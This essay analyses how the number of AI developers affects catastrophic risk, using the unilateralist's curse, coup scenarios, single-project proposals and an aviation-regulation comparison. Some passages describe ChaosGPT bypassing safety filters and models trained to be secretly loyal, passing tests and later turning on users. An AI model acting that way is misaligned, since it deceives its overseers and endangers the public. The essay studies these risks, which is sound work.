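Even if deterrence through sabotage were stable, it would cover only part of the risk, because it applies to large projects that a rival government can see and regards as a threat. A company could have a serious accident with a much smaller project, and foreign intelligence services might have no reason to intervene beforehand. Sabotage also doesn't work against a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For that risk, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on separate measures, chiefly tighter control of chips and better protection of model weights against theft.

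## The view that each added developer adds danger

Many people who worry about AI think safety depends on the least careful developer, which may be a company too obscure for any foreign government to sabotage. On this view, a new company can't reduce the danger unless it changes how the others behave, because the least careful developer is still there. If the new company is less careful than all the others, it increases the danger.

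### Why one developer may be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Even if the best companies have excellent practices, he wrote, the worst ones "can still be a danger to everyone". He pointed out that some AI companies had been negligent about the sexualisation of children in their current models, and he doubted they would do better at keeping future models under control. The two problems differ technically, but a company has to spend money on safeguards to prevent either.

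The same argument shaped Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic used to promise that it would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It will not commit to following those recommendations alone. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic reasons, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

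The view that each added developer adds danger can weaken the caution it is meant to support, because every developer can excuse itself by pointing to a worse one. By stopping, a developer would remove its own share of the risk. If ten developers each carry an independent 5% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, the total yearly risk is 40.1%, and it falls to 37.0% if one stops. Anthropic thinks a responsible developer would give up too much for this small gain, including its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

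Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, took a similar position in November 2026. He wrote that a good outcome was possible but probably required the whole industry to change course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Amodei and Wang both work for companies that might gain from rules that burden smaller competitors, and some sceptics suspect that talk of doomsday will lead to such rules. But people outside these companies have made the same case. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on who should make decisions about AI, compares a rash release to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an avoidable disaster that harmed people far beyond the companies involved.

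The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than humans, goes further. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sums up its position. MIRI's Aaron Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building such AI with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". If he is right, the most careful developer is about as dangerous as the least careful, and the number of developers mainly affects how soon the disaster comes. If one developer had a 90% chance of causing it, a second independent developer with the same chance would raise the total only to 99%. Extra developers raise the total by a much larger proportion when each one's risk is small.

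Some actors might cause harm on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT, an open-source project that appeared a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. It bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". The agent gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but did no damage. Hendrycks and colleagues also quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, who argues that people should not resist being succeeded by AI. A developer who agreed with him might understand the consequences and go ahead anyway.

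Amodei worries most about people who want to kill but lack the skill. He argues that the desire and the skill have rarely gone together until now, because someone able to make a contagious weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it was not able to make a contagious agent. A capable model without effective safeguards could supply the missing skill.

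### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful developer with good intentions can cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how a group of well-meaning actors can do harm just because any one of them can act alone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

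Their model starts with *N* actors, each able to take a step that affects everyone. The step's true value to the common good, *V*\*, is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each actor's estimate equals *V*\* plus a random error, independent of everybody else's, and the actor takes the step if the estimate is above zero.

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. If the step is harmful, an actor takes it only when its error is large enough to turn a negative value into a positive estimate, which means larger than −*V*\*. The actor holds back with probability *F*(−*V*\*). Since the errors are independent, all *N* actors hold back with probability *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

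*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*

This is the formula for at least one failure among independent developers, except that each actor's chance of failing now comes from its misjudgments.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. They work through the case of *V*\* = −1, where the harm from the step is about the size of a typical error. *F*(1) is 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time.

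| Actors able to take the step | Chance that someone takes it, *V*\* = −1 | Chance that someone takes it, *V*\* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

Each of these actors wants only what is best for everyone, and their errors average zero, so the group's average estimate is about right. But the group's behaviour depends on its highest estimate, which with ten actors is on average about 1.5 above the true value. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. Excessive caution does not balance this out, because when a step is good and some actors wrongly hold back, another actor takes it.

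Bias would change the probabilities, but the danger would still grow with *N*. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out in a note that this is true even if everyone is too pessimistic. If ten actors all underestimate the value of the step by 1 on average, there is still a 21% chance that at least one of them takes it when *V*\* = −1, compared with 16% for a single unbiased actor.

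The argument is weaker for plainly terrible steps, as the second column of percentages shows, because only a huge misjudgment would lead someone to take one. The curse matters most when the harm is no larger than the errors people commonly make. Errors about AI may well be as large as the harm. Scher says that in a survey of AI researchers the median estimate was something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the danger of an AI takeover.

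Bostrom and colleagues also give historical examples, including one from the origins of nuclear weapons. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He guessed that scientists elsewhere had noticed too, but at first told nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat's story fits the model well, but a few chosen cases can't show how often the curse does harm.

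### Setting a higher bar

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. Actors who could each take a step alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. Each actor can work out how much caution this requires without consulting the others. Its decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so it should estimate the step's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it.

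Suppose there are two actors, and the true values of possible steps vary around zero as widely as the actors' errors in estimating them. An actor that estimates a step's value at 0.54 should expect half of that to be error, which leaves 0.27. If the other actor uses the same threshold of 0.54 and has declined to act, the first should lower its estimate by about another 0.27, to zero. So 0.54 is the lowest estimate at which acting is worthwhile. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

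With four actors and *V*\* = −1, the higher bar cuts the chance that someone takes the harmful step from 50% to 9%. When the step is good (*V*\* = 1), the bar lowers the chance that someone acts only from 99.9% to 94%. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) shows that if the actors are identical and share one goal, none of them can do better by abandoning the best common rule. But competing companies have different goals, and they may not know how many others could take the same step.

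Talking would help more, because actors who pool their evidence can correct one another's errors. But some may not know that the others exist, and some will still disagree after hearing all the evidence. The dispute may also be about whether to share information, since a company that explains to its rivals why a new training method is dangerous may teach them how to use it.

Actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to one person or a majority vote. Even an arbitrary rule for choosing that person, such as picking the tallest, works well. With five actors and *V*\* = −1, the chance of a wrong decision is 58% if each can act alone, 16% if one unbiased person decides, and about 3% if they vote and respect the result. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held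 until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

AI companies have not handed over the decision in this way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so a dozen companies each apply their own rules to their own models. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. Bostrom and colleagues argue that national regulators would not be enough, because each country would decide for itself and the one most favourable to a project would allow it. Anthropic similarly wants countries to harmonise their standards.

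### Would rational actors fall for it?

The curse depends on each actor following its own estimate, and game theorists object that a rational actor wouldn't do this. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, develops the objection using a result about juries from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998).

Suppose three scientists could each publish the same discovery. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist judges correctly 75% of the time. One of them thinks publication would be good. Her choice matters only if the other two stay silent, and if they follow their own judgments, their silence means that both think it would be bad. With two opinions against one, the chance that publication is good is only 25%, so she stays silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, the others would stay silent whatever they thought, so their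 silence is not evidence and she should trust her own judgment again. In the stable solution, scientists who favour publication publish only some of the time, at random.

The essay's equations imply that, in a group of fifteen scientists, each one who favours publication should publish with a probability of about 15%.

| Who decides | Bad discovery gets out | Good discovery stays secret |
|---|---|---|
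| One scientist | 25% | 25% |
| Any of fifteen, each following their own judgment | 99% | almost 0% |
| Any of fifteen, each allowing for the curse | 43% | 18% |
| Fifteen by majority vote | 2% | 2% |

This is a serious objection to the idea that every added developer adds danger. When the scientists allow for the curse, a bad discovery gets out about 44% of the time with two scientists and 42% with a thousand, so almost all the extra danger comes from adding the second scientist. But even fifteen rational scientists who cannot communicate make more mistakes overall than one scientist alone, and far more than fifteen who vote.

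Experiments suggest that people make some of this allowance. In a jury that must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote for guilt matters only if all the others also vote for guilt, so a strategic juror may vote to convict even when her own evidence points to innocence. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave groups of three or six people an equivalent task, and a large fraction voted this way. The individual votes matched the theory better than the groups' final decisions did.

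An AI company would find the calculation harder than a juror does, because a juror knows that the others have heard the same case and have to vote. A rival that has not released a certain kind of model may have judged it too dangerous, but it may also have failed to build one or be planning a release next month. A company that doesn't know the reason can't tell how strongly the lack of a release suggests danger.

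### Dissenters who were right

People who defied their peers have done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. In the 2013 version, they add Galileo, who under a strict reading of the principle should have obeyed the Church, and concede that this is embarrassing.

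"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" answers that past societies may have had far too much conformity. If people were already too afraid to act alone, the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, and removing it would have made matters worse. Whether to apply the principle therefore depends on whether a group's members already act alone too rarely or too often. Scholars in Galileo's time had strong reasons to keep quiet. AI companies earn money and prestige by releasing models, so they seem unlikely to have an excess of caution for the curse to offset. An employee who wants to reveal a hidden danger is in a position closer to Ellsberg's, and a rule of deferring to colleagues could silence a warning that the public needs.

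Who gets a vote matters for the same reason. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. A vote among AI companies would leave out nearly everyone their decisions affect, and could help the companies act as a cartel. The 2013 paper illustrates this with mafia bosses, whose inability to cooperate benefits everyone else.

### When one actor can block a good step

The curse also works in reverse when a step needs everyone's agreement, because a single actor who underrates the step can stop it. Suppose a joint pause in AI development would be good, with *V*\* = 1, and four developers must all agree to it. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 50%, the same as the chance that at least one of four wrongly takes a step worth −1. With nine developers, it is 79%.

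In the model, one company can release a system alone, while a pause needs every company to join, but both outcomes depend on the developer least worried about AI. Adding developers therefore makes a release more likely and a pause less likely. To correct for this, a developer that has doubts about a pause should agree to it anyway unless its estimate of the pause's value is well below zero (below −1 with four developers).

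National interest makes the problem harder. The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares comes with a proposed treaty under which states would stop work that moves the world closer to AI far smarter than humans. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), heads of government face a choice in which wrongly refusing to sign could mean human extinction, but signing may leave their country economically and militarily behind those that don't. A government could therefore accept that the danger is real and still refuse, and better judgment alone won't remove this conflict of interests.

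Part of Anthropic's policy has the same weakness. The company promises to delay its most capable models if necessary to match its competitors' safety, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that the risk is contained. A single competitor that can't show this is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it makes a separate promise to delay if it has a clear lead, for as long as the lead is significant.

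### How well AI fits the model

Publishing a model's weights fits this view best. One company can do it alone, nobody can undo it, and the harm depends little on which company did it. However, once one company has published a model with a dangerous ability, a second such model adds less danger than the first. A developer that declines to publish may also delay the harm by months rather than prevent it. AI Safety Fundamentals notes that about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Huawei researchers released a language model of similar size, and that half a year later roughly six developers had done so.

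Training a dangerous model fits this view less well, because the value of the step depends on who takes it. A company with good security and close monitoring may safely train a model that would escape from a careless one. Companies also differ in whether they can take the step at all. If nine developers could take a step worth −1, the chance that at least one does is 79%, but it falls to 40% if only the three at the frontier have the chips and staff. The 40% figure applies to harms that need the most advanced models, until other developers catch up.

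The assumption of independent judgment is even more doubtful. AI developers read the same research, and Amodei observes that they use broadly similar methods to train their models and make them safe. If half the variance in each developer's error comes from a source they all share, the chance that at least one of ten developers goes ahead when *V*\* = −1 falls from 82% to 54%. If they all made the same error, it would be 16%, as for a single developer. Shared errors also make votes and discussions less useful, since companies that have all overlooked the same danger can't warn one another about it.

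Profit makes a harmful release more likely. Suppose a company's private gain from a release counts in its decision as much as half a typical error in judging the release's value. Its chance of taking a step worth −1 rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of four such companies takes it rises from 50% to 77%. Private gain was left out of the original model to show that the danger can arise without selfishness, so the model's figures may be too low for commercial developers.

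The risk also depends on what happens after a developer decides to go ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because years of trials will catch any real problem. Armstrong argues that the curse is most dangerous where society has no such checks: rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He expected future AI to fit all three descriptions. The US federal government has since arranged for intelligence agencies to screen frontier models before release. But participation is voluntary, according to TVW, and a developer convinced that its model is safe has the least reason to submit it.

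## The view that a few decision-makers are the greater danger

If the least careful developer sets the level of danger, an obvious remedy is to have fewer developers or, at the extreme, a single project that a government runs or closely supervises. Critics think this would replace a risk of accidents with a political risk. Whoever ran the project would control the most capable AI and might use it to take over a country or the world, and nobody else would have the means to stop them. A permanent takeover would be a terminal catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what its operators asked.

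Concentration of power is not a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably asks anyone who predicts that it will lead to disaster to explain how that power would become harmful and why the available ways to correct it would fail. Research on AI-enabled coups is the most detailed attempt to explain this.

### How a small group could take over

Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to carry out policies, so a would-be dictator must win over or frighten many people, any of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI would remove the need for their cooperation, so that a handful of people, or just one, could carry out a coup even in an established democracy.

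A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. Petrov and Arkhipov were able to help prevent a nuclear war because they could refuse to go along. An automated chain of command would have no people who could do that, so its designers would have to build in the ability to refuse.

A senior figure at an AI company could also attempt a coup by training a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model might pass every test, then turn against its users after an army has installed it in its weapons. Companies use existing models to help build new ones, so a secretly loyal model could make its successors loyal to the same person.

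Even if a model has no hidden loyalty, a few insiders might have sole use of it, and it might be far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their own unreleased models, warns that companies could acquire the intelligence and cyber capabilities of a state without democratic checks. It also describes an unplanned takeover, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations and can no longer overrule the company.

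The winner's hold on power would depend on the size of its lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead in time makes the leader more and more capable relative to its rivals, even when all of them follow the same path. Suppose one developer stays six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to three months, the same lead makes it 4 times as capable, and at one month, 64 times.

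A race that starts with several developers may therefore end with fewer. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, becomes a de facto world government. This would require very rapid AI-driven progress. The paper also considers the possibility that bottlenecks slow the leader down and competitors soon catch up.

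This argument depends on AI being able to replace most soldiers, officials and engineers. If an army still needed people to repair its drones, or a country needed them to run its power stations, those people would keep some of their power to refuse.

Having more AI developers makes a coup harder only if the loyal systems can stop a disloyal one. Suppose an army buys its AI from one company, with a 5% chance that the system has a secret loyalty. If the army instead buys from three companies with the same independent risk, and a coup needs two disloyal systems, the chance falls to 0.7%. But if one disloyal system is enough, the chance rises to 14%. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend several independent suppliers for critical government systems, but they note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

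### What disappears with the last competitor

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very capable AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. In it, Hadshar and Davidson ask what would change if the Western AGI projects merged. The merged project would have its former rivals' chips and staff, and would escape several restraints those rivals had placed on it.

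Competitors are among the few outsiders with the expertise to recognise a dangerous model and a commercial reason to say so. If a company's chief scientist wrongly believes that a safety test is reliable, a rival's researchers may try the same test and find the flaw. If there were only one project, the correction would have to come from a subordinate or an auditor who depends on the project for access. Secret loyalties would also be easier to hide, because fewer independent experts would be looking for them.

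Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, because a company that keeps a much better model to itself gives up revenue and risks losing customers to a rival. A single project would lose little by hoarding its best model. Broad access could help prevent a coup, since courts, newspapers, opposition parties and foreign governments could use comparable AI to detect a plot or defend themselves. Hadshar and Davidson think it would also let people improve their lives in ways they never could before, so losing it would be a large harm even if nobody attempted a coup.

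They also expect a single project to become closer to the government, because the president has limited attention and can work more closely with one project than with five. A company and a government that might have checked each other could become one centre of power.

When several companies develop AI, at least one can refuse to go along with a bad decision. Staff who object can leave for a competitor, and customers can switch. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* treats the early 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense as a sign of tighter state control. Anthropic could resist the department, but the department could turn to other companies. A refusal protects the public only if the remaining companies also refuse or can't supply what the government wants.

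### Who decides inside a company

Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta because his shares carry more votes than ordinary ones. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. Counting companies can therefore overstate how many people share in the decisions, since at some companies one person has the final say. If one person controlled two developers, there would be fewer final decision-makers than companies.

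Companies controlled by individuals may also differ more in how they behave. A board tends to outvote its most extreme members, while a founder in control can act on an unusual view of the danger. Some founder-led companies may therefore be much more careful than average, and others much less.

The unilateralist's curse suggests how much this could matter. If a release would do harm about as large as the typical error in judging it, there is a 50% chance that at least one of four founders wrongly approves it. If each company instead has a board of five independent members who vote, the chance that at least one board wrongly approves it is 12%. Board members who owe their seats to the founder would be less independent, so the real difference would be smaller.

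Unusually careful founders can't make up for careless ones, because they can't recall a model that someone else has published. The wider variation in founders' caution therefore adds danger whenever one company can do the harm alone.

Founder control could help, though, if the whole industry is heading for disaster. A typical board will go along with the industry, but a founder with firm control could stop without asking shareholders who want higher profits. Founders also have their own lives to lose. But if the danger is a seizure of power, founder control is the worst arrangement, because nobody in the company can dismiss the person most able to attempt it.

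The people with formal authority over a company don't always control it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The staff had this influence because the company could not run without them, and they would lose it if AI could do their jobs. They used it to restore the chief executive's power, so staff influence does not always limit the person at the top.

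### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Some opponents of concentration believe that the leading companies are already using safety to shut out competitors. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that the major companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. He wanted the US government to mediate or at least enable their discussions, partly because competitors who agree among themselves on how fast to move may break antitrust law.

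David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that quotes him, agrees with him. Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The column's example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

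The economic part of the argument is that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. An audit that costs $10 million a year (an invented figure) would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle" and suspects that open models are the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI have most to fear from.

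Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer, made the charge more broadly in a post that the newsletter article *A 21st Century East India Company* reproduces. He describes the incumbents' instinct as "Centralize control, gatekeep compute, fuse state and corporate power, and call it safety." He compares this with the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption because terrorists and hostile states might use it. He argues that the restrictions held back American software, and that online commerce and secure communication flourished once the government dropped them.

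Critics of monopoly have made the same accusation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They still want AI safety talks, but under a different structure.

A company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, so we can't judge whether AI is dangerous from Anthropic's motives. The point about fixed costs doesn't depend on motives. It matters here because a rule that drives out competitors could reduce accidents while making it easier to seize power. Legislators can spare small companies by applying a rule only above a certain amount of computation, as the European Union and California do. But a new company would then face the full cost just as it approached the frontier, where it could do the most to check the leading companies.

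Townhall suggests making companies liable for damage instead, because the cost of liability grows with the harm a product does rather than falling equally on large and small firms. Liability may work well for recoverable disasters, but after a terminal catastrophe there would be no courts to sue in, or only courts controlled by the new rulers.

### The case for a single project

Altman said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he didn't think it likely on the current path. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, demands public ownership because he considers AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He too fears concentrated power, but in private companies rather than the state. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes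 this and notes that people have called for central control during every major technological revolution.

Others want an international project. Aaron Scher of MIRI and his co-authors have proposed one that would proceed cautiously under global monitoring, as a condition for lifting a worldwide halt on advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a project could give safety research more time and make development more democratic, but concedes that a successful project could become very powerful compared with any single member country. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours an international project, so it is possible to oppose a single Western project without opposing every kind of merger.

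Security is one of the better arguments for merging. If each of three companies has an independent 4% chance of having its model stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 11.5%. One equally secure project would have a 4% chance, and it could probably be better protected, with help from government security agencies. But a single project would be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it sooner and with more effort. Hadshar and Davidson add that a very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. In this example, the single project's risk would have to almost triple to cancel the benefit of merging.

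A single project is also easier to audit, because inspectors would have one organisation to learn about and one set of records to check. But auditors can compare several companies with each other, and a government that owned the project might be reluctant to publish a damaging report about it.

Some mathematical models treat racing between companies as a major cause of carelessness, and a merger would end the race between the companies that merged. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to improve safety less than these models suggest. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Companies also compete to look responsible, by publishing safety research or selling safer products to customers who can tell the difference. It is uncertain how far this offsets the pressure to cut corners.

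The race with other countries would continue even if the American companies merged. The United States had a single atomic bomb project during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union still tested its own bomb in 1949. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry leads both companies and countries to neglect safety. A merger would deal only with the rivalry between American companies. Sarah Kreps disagrees with him about speed. She thinks that the long period in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are to AGI is more dangerous than AGI's arrival, and that a faster and more open race could therefore make conflict less likely.

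A merged American project might have more time for safety. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and pooling its chips adds three months. It could then pause for up to nine months before China caught up. But if China merged its own projects in response and gained four months, the American lead would shrink to five months. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to approve a pause. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, propose an openly selective "AI cartel" of states and companies. Its members would stay separate but enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.

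Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single Western project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress their uncertainty. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many other researchers' estimates. Someone who shares Scher's view of that risk could accept everything they say about coups and still prefer one project, provided it would be more cautious.

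Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think the question is moot because the industry will merge anyway as training gets more expensive. They argue that a second company can still make money as long as total revenue is more than double the cost of building the system. If training costs $10 billion and the market is worth $25 billion, two companies can split the revenue and each make a profit. To stop the leader from pulling too far ahead, a government could require it to sell rivals its older models, such as those trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best one.

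Governments are becoming more involved in AI without merging the companies. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies but sees nationalisation beginning through shareholdings, subsidies, procurement and control over access to chips. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. A small non-voting stake would add no new decision-maker, but it would give the government a financial interest in the success of a company it is supposed to supervise.

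At the end of 2026, the United States had several AI companies policing themselves rather than a single project. President Trump appointed four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) says they also want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

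### Adding the two risks together

Adding developers can raise the risk of an accident while lowering the risk of a takeover, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that over some fixed period each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a terminal accident, so that the accident risk with *n* developers is 1 − 0.98^*n*. Suppose also that a lone developer has a 10% chance of seizing lasting power, and that the total risk of a seizure with *n* developers is 0.10/*n*.

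| Developers | Accident risk | Seizure risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.0% | 19.3% |

Two developers are best here, and three are almost as good. Adding the percentages overstates the chance of catastrophe because it double-counts the cases in which both would have happened. Correcting for this changes each total by at most about a quarter of a percentage point, and two is still the best number.

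The best number of developers depends on the ratio of seizure risk to accident risk. Let *p* be each developer's accident risk and *s* the seizure risk with a single developer. When *p* is small, the total accident risk with *n* developers is roughly *np*, and the combined risk *np* + *s*/*n* is smallest when its two terms are equal, at *n* = √(*s*/*p*). With the original figures, this is about 2.2.

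| Accident risk per developer | Seizure risk with one developer | Best number | Sum at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 2 | 9.0% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4 or 5 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 2, barely ahead of 1 | 14.8% |
| 2% | 40% | 5 | 17.6% |
| 2% | 2% | 1 | 4.0% |

The sum also gives a permanent dictatorship the same weight as an accident that kills everyone. Someone who thought the dictatorship only a fifth as bad would count the 10% as 2% and prefer a single developer, as in the last row. So two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about the best number of developers.

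The weakest assumption is that the seizure risk falls as 0.10/*n*. Each new developer also has a leader who might try to seize power. For two developers to have a total seizure risk of 5%, each leader's chance of success must fall to about 2.5%, a quarter of the lone developer's 10%. If it only halved, the total would stay near 10%, and one developer would be safer than two. For the risk to fall as assumed, rivals must be able to detect and resist one another's attempts, but this may be little threat to a leader who is 64 times as capable as the nearest rival.

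The accident part of the sum is also open to doubt. If all accidents came from one shared fault, extra developers would not raise the 2% accident risk, and the total risk with ten developers would be only 3%.

With the original figures, making a single project safer against accidents would not justify a merger. Even with no risk of accidents, its 10% seizure risk would exceed the 9% risk from two ordinary developers. Cutting its seizure risk to below 7% would make it the better choice. Hadshar and Davidson describe a design that might help, in which the central project would be limited to carrying out the first, most expensive stage of training and testing the result for safety. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. But Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan they considered nearly robust enough, because a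 project that became more powerful than its overseers could ignore their limits.

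## The view that rules matter more than numbers

Limits on a powerful AI project do little if nobody can enforce them, whether there is one project or ten. Some people conclude that enforcement matters more than the number of developers. They argue that many companies under one strict standard could be safer than a few that set their own.

The arithmetic supports this view if the standard is strict enough. In the earlier example, two independent developers, each with a 5% yearly risk, together pose a yearly risk of 9.75%. If a standard cut each developer's risk to 0.5%, ten developers would together pose a risk of 4.9%. But if it only halved each developer's risk, the ten would pose a risk of 22.4%.

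A common rule is a single limit that binds every developer. A company that spends three months on safety tests falls behind if its rivals skip them, but not if they all have to run them. When one company fails, a regulator can make all the others fix the same fault. Unlike a merger, a common rule also leaves several companies able to check one another.

### Civil aviation

Civil aviation has hundreds of airlines and very few disasters. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, reports that in 2025 airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers on 38 million scheduled flights and had 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures. Four of the accidents were fatal, about one for every 9.5 million flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts accidents differently and found 51, eight of them fatal, which is still fewer than one fatal accident for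 every four million flights.

ICAO's members agree on minimum standards, and each country licenses its own pilots and certifies its own airlines and aircraft. Other countries accept those licences if they meet the minimum. ICAO can't ground an airline, but a country can keep foreign airlines out of its airspace, as the European Union does with carriers it considers unsafe. An airline from a country with poor oversight may have to improve or lose its routes.

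After a crash, the country where it happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft can take part. Investigators look for causes rather than blame, which makes people more willing to admit mistakes. If they find a faulty part, regulators can order every operator of that aircraft to replace it, so airlines can learn from a crash on another continent.

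This works even though enforcement is patchy. ICAO audits how well its members oversee aviation, and the average score in 2025 was only 69%. National regulators were weakest at resolving known safety problems, employing enough qualified staff and keeping up inspections. IATA also worries that late accident investigations are holding back improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

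Aviation accident figures vary a good deal from year to year. ICAO (2025) put the accident rate at 1.87 per million departures in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024. Deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of the 387 deaths to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad.

Rules are only part of the reason aviation is safe. Engines, navigation and weather forecasts have also improved, and airlines have strong reasons of their own to avoid accidents that kill their customers and crews. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, could mostly harm people who had never dealt with the company responsible.

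### Learning from disasters

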